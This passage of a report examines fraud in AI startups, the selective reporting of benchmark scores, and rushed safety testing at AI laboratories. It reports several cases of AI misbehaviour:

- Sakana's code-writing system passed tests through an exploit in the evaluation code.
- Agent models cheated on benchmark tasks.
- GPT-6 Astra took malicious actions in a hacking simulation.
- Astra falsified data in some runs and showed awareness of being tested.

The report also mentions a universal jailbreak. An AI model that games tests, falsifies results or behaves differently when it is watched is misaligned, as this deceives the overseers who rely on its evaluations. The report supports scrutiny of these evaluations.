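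Morris's article, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for a significant share of the orders in 2021, and that at least some potential investors had not known this. Nate could not complete its next funding round, shut down in January 2023 and returned nothing to shareholders. The SEC attributes the failed round to the article, though venture funding was also falling in 2022 and Nate's order numbers had dropped back after an expensive promotion.

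In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the SEC sued him on the same day. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of June 2026, the criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The firm called the case the first about false AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement. Much of the argument will probably be about intent. Saniger's lawyers could point out that Nate had real AI staff and that his email about success rates was partly hypothetical, "assuming" a user base that represented the whole world. If prosecutors can prove that Nate had a hidden dashboard and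 standby engineers, an honest mistake would be hard to believe.

The misleading claim in the Nate case was also tied much more closely to a funding round than the Google or Tesla videos were. Saniger allegedly gave the false figure in answer to a question from an investor who was deciding whether to invest.

### Nikola's rolling truck

The best-documented staged film in a fraud case did not involve AI. On 1 December 2016, Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, unveiled a hydrogen-electric truck called the Nikola One and said that it "fully functions and works". The truck had no gears or motors. Staff had mounted tablet computers in the cab to display pictures of a speedometer and maps, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Nikola Corporation CEO Trevor Milton Charged In Securities Fraud Scheme*.

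In January 2018, Nikola released a video in which its truck seemed to drive along a flat road. To film it, a crew towed the truck to the top of a hill, and the driver released the brakes and let it roll down.

Nikola was still private then. It went public in 2020 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that is already listed. Milton promoted Nikola heavily on social media, television and podcasts, often when the rules for an ordinary IPO would have restricted what he could say. Prosecutors built their case on statements he made between November 2019 and September 2020, which also included claims about hydrogen that Nikola had never produced and "billions" in orders that customers could mostly cancel at will. The video helped show that he knew the truck did not work, but was only a small part of the scheme.

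In September 2020, Hindenburg Research, which had bet that Nikola's share price would fall, published a report accusing the company of "an intricate fraud". In one of the report's tests, a rental car left in neutral rolled down the same two-mile stretch of road and reached 56 mph, according to The Drive's *Electric Truck Startup Nikola Rejects Fraud Allegations*. Nikola replied that it had described the truck only as "In Motion" and never as moving under its own power. That was true of the caption, but few viewers would question whether a truck travelling along a road was moving under its own power.

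Anyone who could find the road could have done this at any time in the previous two and a half years. A guest at the unveiling could have asked Milton to drive the truck a few metres. Ordinary investors had no access to the vehicle and may not have imagined that a company would film one rolling downhill. Some professional investors knew more about Nikola's technology, and prosecutors say that certain institutions sold their shares at a significant profit while small investors were buying. These professionals had little financial reason to publish what they knew, whereas Hindenburg stood to gain if the share price fell. Almost nobody can bet against a private company such as Nate, so exposing one depends more on staff, customers and journalists.

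The company agreed in December 2021 to pay $125 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. In October 2022, a jury convicted Milton on one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him on a second securities fraud count (Godoy, 2022, *U.S. jury convicts Nikola founder of fraud*). The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and fined him $1 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*).

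President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025. Two weeks earlier, prosecutors had asked the court to make him repay shareholders nearly $700 million, but the pardon ended that request, according to Axios' *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump* (2025). In September 2025, the SEC (2025) permanently dropped its own case against him, calling this an exercise of its discretion. In a statement included in a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) document, Milton blames short sellers for investors' losses and says that the pardon and the dismissal "demonstrate no laws were broken".

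Judges have not accepted that reading. In Nikola's bankruptcy case, Judge Thomas Horan wrote that the pardon clearly contained no finding of innocence, and Milton is appealing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nikola Bankruptcy Appeal Tests the Reach of Trump's Pardon Power*. Bloomberg Government's *Nikola Founder Loses 9th Cir. Appeal to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2026) reports that Milton also failed to overturn a $167 million arbitration award that Nikola had won against him over the SEC penalty. In September 2026, a judge allowed an investor lawsuit against him to go ahead despite the pardon, as Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon*.

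### Invented customers and revenue

Some companies that presented themselves to investors as AI companies allegedly lied mainly about how much business they had. Better technical testing would have done little to expose them, because the software might have worked well even if hardly anyone was paying for it.

Joonko offered AI software to help employers find job candidates from under-represented groups. In June 2024, the SEC charged its founder, Ilit Raz, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, and federal prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case. In its press release, *SEC Charges Founder of AI Hiring Startup Joonko With Fraud*, the SEC alleged that Raz had claimed more than 100 customers, including very large companies, and had supplied fake testimonials from some of them. The agency called it "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Investors could have called a few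 of these companies, using numbers they found themselves, to ask whether they used Joonko, but perhaps the testimonials made that seem unnecessary. The SEC also alleged that Raz forged contracts and bank statements for an investor who became suspicious, so a founder's documents may be no more reliable than a founder's demonstration.

iLearningEngines, which claimed to automate training and other business tasks with AI, went public through a SPAC in April 2024. Hindenburg questioned its revenue that August, and prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against company officers in April 2026. They accused the defendants of exploiting "investor excitement over the AI boom", but Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the indictment describes "a conventional accounting and securities fraud". The useful check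 was to trace large payments to real, independent customers, which auditors and the SPAC's managers were best placed to do. But a SPAC's managers have a reason not to check too closely, since they usually earn little if they fail to complete a merger in time. Public shareholders could not see the bank records and may have assumed that an audit had confirmed the revenue.

The Builder.ai story is less settled because the claims against the company come from press reports rather than court findings. The London company said that AI would make building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza, and it raised more than $450 million before becoming insolvent in 2025. In May of that year, Bloomberg reported that its 2024 revenue was about a quarter of what it had told lenders to expect. Bloomberg also reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other for similar amounts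 in a way that inflated sales. VerSe denied this. Before making a loan, a lender could have compared the revenue figures with customer payments. But payments that two companies send back and forth would look real in a bank statement, so the lender would also have had to ask what each company had bought.

People often say that Builder.ai faked its AI by having 700 engineers in India pretend to be a chatbot. Former engineers told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that this was untrue. The Wall Street Journal had published an earlier and better-sourced complaint in 2019, reporting that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its work AI did and relied mostly on human programmers. Later investors could have read that article and asked to watch the software build an app. Some may have done so and been happy to back a business that used a lot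 of human labour.

The advertising company Kubient combined the two kinds of deception. Its product, KAI, was AI software for detecting fake views of online adverts. In its IPO documents, Kubient said that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed "no actual data". The former chief executive pleaded guilty to related criminal charges and was sentenced to one year and one day, according to Quinn Emanuel. This case is the most relevant to AI testing because the company allegedly made up a test result to help sell shares to the public. A customer whose data Kubient claimed to have scanned could have exposed the deception by confirming whether it had ever sent Kubient any data. The company's auditors and the banks selling its shares could have asked to see the raw output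 or to watch KAI run again on a small sample. In the title of its announcement, the SEC accused the chief executive of lying to auditors, which may help explain why the audit did not stop him.

### Why investors check less in a boom

Checking takes time and money, and an investor who takes too long may lose the deal to someone else. In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007), the economists Paul Povel, Rajdeep Singh and Andrew Winton modelled how this affects fraud. In their model, companies are either sound or weak, and each has a public report that looks good or bad. A weak company can fake a good report. Investors can fund a company based on its report, reject it, or pay to find out whether it is sound.

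A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose an investment of $5 million doubles in value if the company is sound and becomes worthless if it isn't. A check costs $200,000 and always reveals the truth. Let p be the investor's estimate, after reading the report, of the chance that the company is sound. In millions of dollars, the expected profits are:

- from rejecting the company: 0
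- from checking, then investing only if it is sound: 5p − 0.2
- from investing without a check: 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5

The investor pays for a check only when p is between 4% and 96%. Below that range it is better to reject the company without checking, and above it, to invest without checking. General optimism about an industry raises p for every company in it.

| Mood of the market | Company with a good report | Company with a bad report | What a weak company gains by faking a good report |
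|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | p = 60%, investor checks | p = 3%, investor rejects | Very little, since the check exposes it |
| Optimistic | p = 97%, investor pays unchecked | p = 70%, investor checks | Money it could not otherwise get |
| Euphoric | p = 99%, investor pays unchecked | p = 97%, investor pays unchecked | Nothing, since it would get the money anyway |

Fraud is therefore most tempting in good times, but not in the very best. If too many weak companies fake their reports, a good report becomes less convincing, p drops below 96%, and investors start checking again, which limits fraud to some extent. Povel, Singh and Winton use the model to explain why fraud peaks towards the end of a boom and comes to light in the bust that follows. They also show that requiring companies to publish more can sometimes increase fraud, because investors with more public information may do less checking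 of their own.

In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (2010), Tracy Yue Wang, Winton and Xiaoyun Yu looked for this pattern among US companies going public. Researchers see only the frauds that somebody catches. If 3% of companies in each of two industries are caught committing fraud, but investigators catch 30% of frauds in one industry and 60% in the other, the true rates are 10% and 5%. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of getting caught. They found that companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when optimism was extremely high. Executives' short-term pay and weaker monitoring by investors also played a part.

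That fits the theory well, though the separation depends on assumptions about which factors affect only detection. The study looked at IPOs, where companies have to publish far more than Nate ever did, so applying its result to private AI funding is reasonable but untested. Investors have put a lot of money into AI companies in 2026, which would put the industry in either the optimistic row or the euphoric one, and the predictions about fraud in those two rows are opposite.

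Nate fits the timing in the theory, since it raised most of its money in the 2021 boom and collapsed after the market turned. But in the model, a check reveals the truth. Nate's investor asked the right question and, if the SEC is correct, got a false answer. Joonko allegedly gave a suspicious investor forgeries. Both investors depended on the founder for evidence, so spending more on the same kind of check might not have helped.

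The cases in this section are also weak evidence of how common fraud is, because they include only frauds that somebody caught, often after the company had run out of money. Subtler exaggerations are less likely to lead to charges. The cases don't show that established AI laboratories defraud their investors, either. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that millions of people use every day, so they could not hide a complete lack of capability behind a call centre. They could more easily exaggerate by publishing real but carefully chosen test scores.

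## How benchmark scores are selected for a launch

A developer can publish an accurate benchmark score and still give people the wrong idea of its model. It might test many variants and report only the best, or use far more computing power on the test than customers will get. It might test a checkpoint it never releases, leave out the benchmarks on which it does badly, or have access to the questions beforehand. The developer did get the score in each case, so these practices are much harder to call fraud than Nate's alleged automation rate.

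### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Every score contains some luck, because a test has a limited number of questions or voters and a model's answers vary from run to run. The standard error measures the typical size of that luck. If a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score, the expected result is:

true level + m(N) × standard error

Here m(N) is the average of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

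| Variants tested | m(N) | Expected luck if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Testing many variants of a model and reporting the best score is like filming many takes of a demonstration and showing the best one. Most of the gain comes from the first 10 variants, and going from 10 to 50 adds only about 7 points.

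Real variants differ in ability. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10. The measured scores will then have a standard deviation of about 14 (the square root of 10² + 10²), and the highest scorer of the 27 should be about 28 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real and half would disappear in a second test. Testing many variants is therefore a sensible way to find a good model. The developer misleads people only if it publishes the score it used to pick the winner, and it can avoid this by retesting the winner on fresh questions.

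### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, people typed a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The site turned the votes into ratings. A model rated 20 points above a rival should win about 53% of their contests, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these ratings.

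Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models that developers were testing under code names. They found 27 such models from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

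To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this difference was within the normal margin of error. It was, since each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. But this supports the researchers' argument, because a developer that can publish the higher score and discard the lower one will benefit from noise on average.

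The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues ran simulations in which testing 10 variants added about 100 points in one case and testing 20 added about 50 in another. LMArena replied that such results depend on how much variation the researchers assume, which is also why their two figures can differ so much. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equal variants.

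LMArena added that the luck fades as new people vote. This helps someone who checks the leaderboard months later, but not someone who reads the launch announcement. If the site combines 2,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, half the luck remains in the score. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

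LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Several of the study's authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere and that the company had models on the leaderboard. Cohere had submitted some of the nine models for the study.

Private testing also gave developers more of the Arena's prompts, which they could use for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI model as the judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much training on Arena data would raise a rating based on human votes.

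### Meta's Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal.

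The choice of checkpoint was a bigger problem here than the luck involved in picking from 27 variants. The score came from an experimental version, so even a million votes would not have made it a measure of the model people could download.

Forlini (2026) recalled in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta had denied reports that it artificially boosted its scores. But The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "Results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A reader of such a results table would assume that a single model had all of those strengths, when no such model existed. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and may have had reason to be harsh, but the wording of Meta's own announcement supports his account of the Arena score.

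### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, later ran it on the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that this version scored about 10%, in results published on 18 April 2025.

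OpenAI appears to have used 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290. With samples of that size, the gap between their scores is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it unless the later problems were also much harder. Epoch suggested that the different problem sets might have contributed, and that OpenAI might have used more computing power, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result, since its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, but most people remembered the 25%.

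A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by using extra computing power to let it reason for longer, or to have it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different numbers. The most common answer in 64 attempts will almost always be correct. The higher score reflects a real ability, but using it costs about 64 times as much as a single attempt, and few customers would pay for that.

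The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, said that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made o3 cheaper and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. These are good reasons to change a product, but such changes led ARC Prize to advise caution about the scores of unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

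OpenAI had a further advantage because it had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still being finalised, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could not share the problems with other companies without OpenAI's written permission.

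Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The Decoder reported that the connection became public on the day OpenAI announced its record score. Epoch explained the ownership and access arrangements only later. By 21 January, Fortune (2025) had described the episode as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

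OpenAI's access to the solutions doesn't prove that it trained o3 on them, and a model that had memorised them would probably have scored much higher than 25%. But even without training on the answers, a developer can benefit from access by trying several checkpoints on the problems and announcing the one that does best. It then benefits from chance in the same way as a developer testing variants on the Arena.

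### Sakana AI's fast code

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, announced in February 2025 that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write code that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. The system wrote kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. Faster kernels could make AI models much cheaper to train. In Sakana's paper, Lange and his colleagues called their collection of results a "Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

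Outsiders soon reran the code, and one found it three times slower than the standard version, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised, repaired the test and said it would revise its paper, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

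A program that does no work can pass a badly designed test. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do no work, and so run very fast, but still pass because the evaluation code reads the output from memory that already holds a correct answer.

Sakana's result was false, not real but selected, and there is no sign that its staff knew about the flaw, but the cause was similar. Sakana's system generated many programs and kept the fastest. If one program in 1,000 exploits the flaw, a search through 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and that program may well appear to be the fastest. An error that would be rare in a random sample can therefore become the headline result. A claimed hundredfold improvement should have prompted someone to check the winning programs by hand.

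Such flaws are still common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, found that leading models could cheat on 16% of 1,968 tasks used to test AI agents.

### Choosing the tests and the rivals' scores

Developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from, as Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out. If two equally good models are compared on 40 tests, each will probably score higher on about 20. Each developer could then publish a table of ten tests on which its own model scored higher, and every number in both tables could be correct.

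A developer also has to decide where to get its competitors' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that only eight developers had rerun all the competing models under one setup. Twenty-two had copied at least some of the scores from other reports. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a competitor's model, but copying makes small differences between scores hard to interpret.

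The setup matters most on tests in which a model works as an agent, using software called a scaffold or harness that gives it instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer that tunes the scaffold for its own model and uses a standard one for competitors' models could easily create a lead of that size, perhaps without intending to.

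Even so, using the best scaffold can be legitimate. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do, such as a safety tester, should test it with the best tools available, but someone choosing between two models needs both tested in the same way.

### How launch scores hold up in 2026

Independent reruns suggest that developers' scores are usually somewhat high, but rarely invented. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compared 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

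That average may overstate the usual gap. The gaps are skewed, so a few large ones probably pull the average up. SPAR's *Methodology* page presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. The study also used an AI model to match tests from different sources and could compare scores on only 15 benchmarks.

Epoch AI found almost no exaggeration in launch scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It compared launch scores with its own results for eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025. The launch scores were about 0.7 points higher on average, and no difference was statistically significant. However, GPQA Diamond is simple to run and leaves developers fewer choices than an agent test does.

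Coding scores can vary more from one tester to another. *dQwen3.5* (2026) reran 18 published evaluations of small language models and found a median difference of about two points, but two coding scores differed by about 13. The paper attributed those two gaps to different choices about how to generate or process the answers. *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, by the commercial tracker LLM Stats, found a correlation of 0.79 between claimed and independent coding results for 49 models. A buyer can therefore learn a good deal from a launch score, but can't rely on it to rank two models a few points apart.

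Most scores never get an independent check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold, although the share was only 7.2% on a broader count. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had published none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders had published about 17% of them.

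OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a good example of current practice. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's reported rate of making things up fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead therefore grew from about 10 points to 20, then shrank to about 15.

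OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections so users could compare models properly. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, including higher scores for two of its models on a health benchmark. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers complained that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the test for made-up answers.

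OpenAI disclosed that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result at any of the model's reasoning settings. The choice of harness mattered even more. The ARC Prize Foundation independently confirmed that Astra scored 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with an especially powerful harness, but measured 63% with the standard one. Both scores are correct, and 63% was still the best of any publicly released model. A customer would need to know which setup was closer to the product on sale.

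### From a launch score to a share price

Investors can use benchmark scores as evidence that a company will keep its customers. In the June 2026 note on Anthropic for PitchBook, Rolfes rated AI companies out of 10 on five measures. Anthropic got 9.0 for "moat durability", or how well a company can hold off competitors, which made up 20% of the total. The first evidence Rolfes gave for this rating was that Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

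Rolfes took these figures from press coverage of Anthropic's launch and from OpenAI's launch post. The 10.6-point gap is about as large as the difference a change of scaffold made in Epoch's tests on the related benchmark, so some of it could come from how each company ran the test. But Rolfes also cited independent results on SWE-bench Verified in which Opus 4.8 was ahead under standard conditions, which makes it more likely that the lead was real.

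Rolfes divided Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by its overall rating of 8.2 to get $117.7 billion "per quality point". If the moat score had been 8.0 instead of 9.0, the overall rating would have been 0.2 lower, a difference of about $24 billion at the same price per point. Rolfes did not present the calculation as a formula for pricing shares, and investors don't have to use it as one, but it gives a sense of how much money can depend on one judgment about a company's technical lead.

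In the note, Rolfes gives more weight to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, than to the benchmark. Claude Code had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and was hard for business customers to replace. Rolfes also estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, so a lead of 10.6 points would shrink to about five within a year. Such a short-lived lead should add little to a company's long-term value, though it might matter a lot if the company is selling shares that month.

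Checking a benchmark score can take longer than closing a funding deal. Independent verification comes weeks to months after a release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). Investors with early access could avoid the wait by testing the model with their own questions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that even after independent scores appear, they are not the most cited.

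## How a launch date shortens safety testing

Developers try to finish most safety tests before launch, because otherwise people may already be using a model with a dangerous flaw by the time it is tested. A fixed launch date can leave too little time for these tests. A late safety test can do more harm than an independent benchmark check that comes a month late, which mostly hurts the investors and buyers who relied on the launch score.

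### Work that takes calendar time

Extra money can speed up safety tests that are mostly computation. If a tester has 5,000 questions about dangerous chemistry and a program to grade the answers, ten times as many computers will finish in about a tenth of the time. Money helps much less with the parts of an evaluation that need people or have to happen in a fixed order.

Testers elicit a model's abilities in rounds. They give it a task, see where it gets stuck, change the prompt or add a tool, and try again. More staff can pursue several ideas at once, but they can't plan each round until they have seen the results of the one before. The most demanding form of elicitation is fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further on specialised data to see what a determined criminal could get out of it. They have to collect the data first, but they can do that while the developer is still training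 the model.

Human trials are slower still. To find out whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers recruit volunteers, give the model to half of them and compare the two groups. A bigger budget pays for more volunteers and a more precise result, but it doesn't shorten a task that takes each volunteer two weeks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a shortcut. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked experts to try their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that never refused, then score how much it would help a novice. This is faster because no novices have to complete the task, but the result is an expert's opinion of what a novice could do, which may be wrong.

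Reviewers also need time to interpret the results. When a model fails a task, they have to work out whether it lacks the ability or the test was broken. AI can sort thousands of transcripts and pick out the odd ones, but people still have to debate what those mean. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of gpt-oss, a set of models anyone can download, the exchange took several weeks. It led OpenAI to change the final tests, which would hardly have been possible if the review had taken place on the eve of the launch.

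Repairs to safeguards come last, and the time for them is the easiest to cut. After engineers change a safeguard, testers have to check that the change works and hasn't broken something else, ideally on the exact version that customers will get. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert work to find a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on many different requests (a "universal jailbreak"). OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so it could not confirm the fix itself. The obstacle may have been technical rather than a lack of time.

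More computing power can shorten only part of a safety evaluation. Suppose a full evaluation takes 30 working days, with 18 for automated runs and 12 for human trials, reviews and repairs that must be done in sequence. With ten times the computing power, the automated runs would take about two days and the whole evaluation about 14. Even unlimited computing power would leave 12 days of work. A developer can save more time by preparing, for example by building the tests on an earlier checkpoint and booking experts in advance. If the launch date leaves only five days after these preparations, the developer has to drop part of the evaluation.

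### What fewer trials leave uncertain

Suppose testers try n times to make a model do something dangerous and it never does. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The table applies this to a team that can run 60 sessions a day.

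| Days of testing | Sessions | 95% upper bound if none fails | Chance of missing a failure that happens once in 500 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5% | 89% |
| 3 | 180 | 1.7% | 70% |
| 5 | 300 | 1% | 55% |
| 10 | 600 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A team with five days can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, and a team with 50 days can rule out those above about 0.1%. A million conversations could then include as many as 10,000 failures after five days of testing, or as many as 1,000 after 50. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

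Failures rare enough for a short test to miss do occur in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions, such as attacks on outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A team with time for only 100 runs of the second version would have had a 67% chance of seeing no malicious actions.

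Real testing departs from the formula, mostly in ways that make a clean record less reassuring. Sessions are rarely independent, because each tester tends to reuse the same few ideas. Suppose ten testers run 30 sessions each, and the results of any one tester's sessions have a correlation of 0.1 with one another. A standard correction divides the 300 sessions by 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 77 independent sessions. The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 4%.

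Criminals look for prompts that make a model fail, and once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. The model's failure rate in ordinary conversations is therefore weak evidence of how well it resists attack. Expert testers also look for weak points, so 300 failed attacks by experts may be better evidence than 300 ordinary conversations. But this evidence goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and after a big enough change the testers have to start counting again from zero.

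Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and running more trials does not solve that problem. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Astra could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. It never did so in another 20,000 runs, in which the prompts explained the harm that false data would do. The formula would put the failure rate under those conditions below about 0.015%. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Automation let Apollo run tens of thousands of trials in three days, but Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time to interpret the results, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

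### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The testers fitted the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

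OpenAI had invited staff to a party celebrating GPT-4o before that testing began. One of the three people complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI had treated a procedure it was proud of as an afterthought.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a different account. He said he had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands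 of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time for its review.

He said a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. One of these was the new voice mode, which OpenAI put off until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

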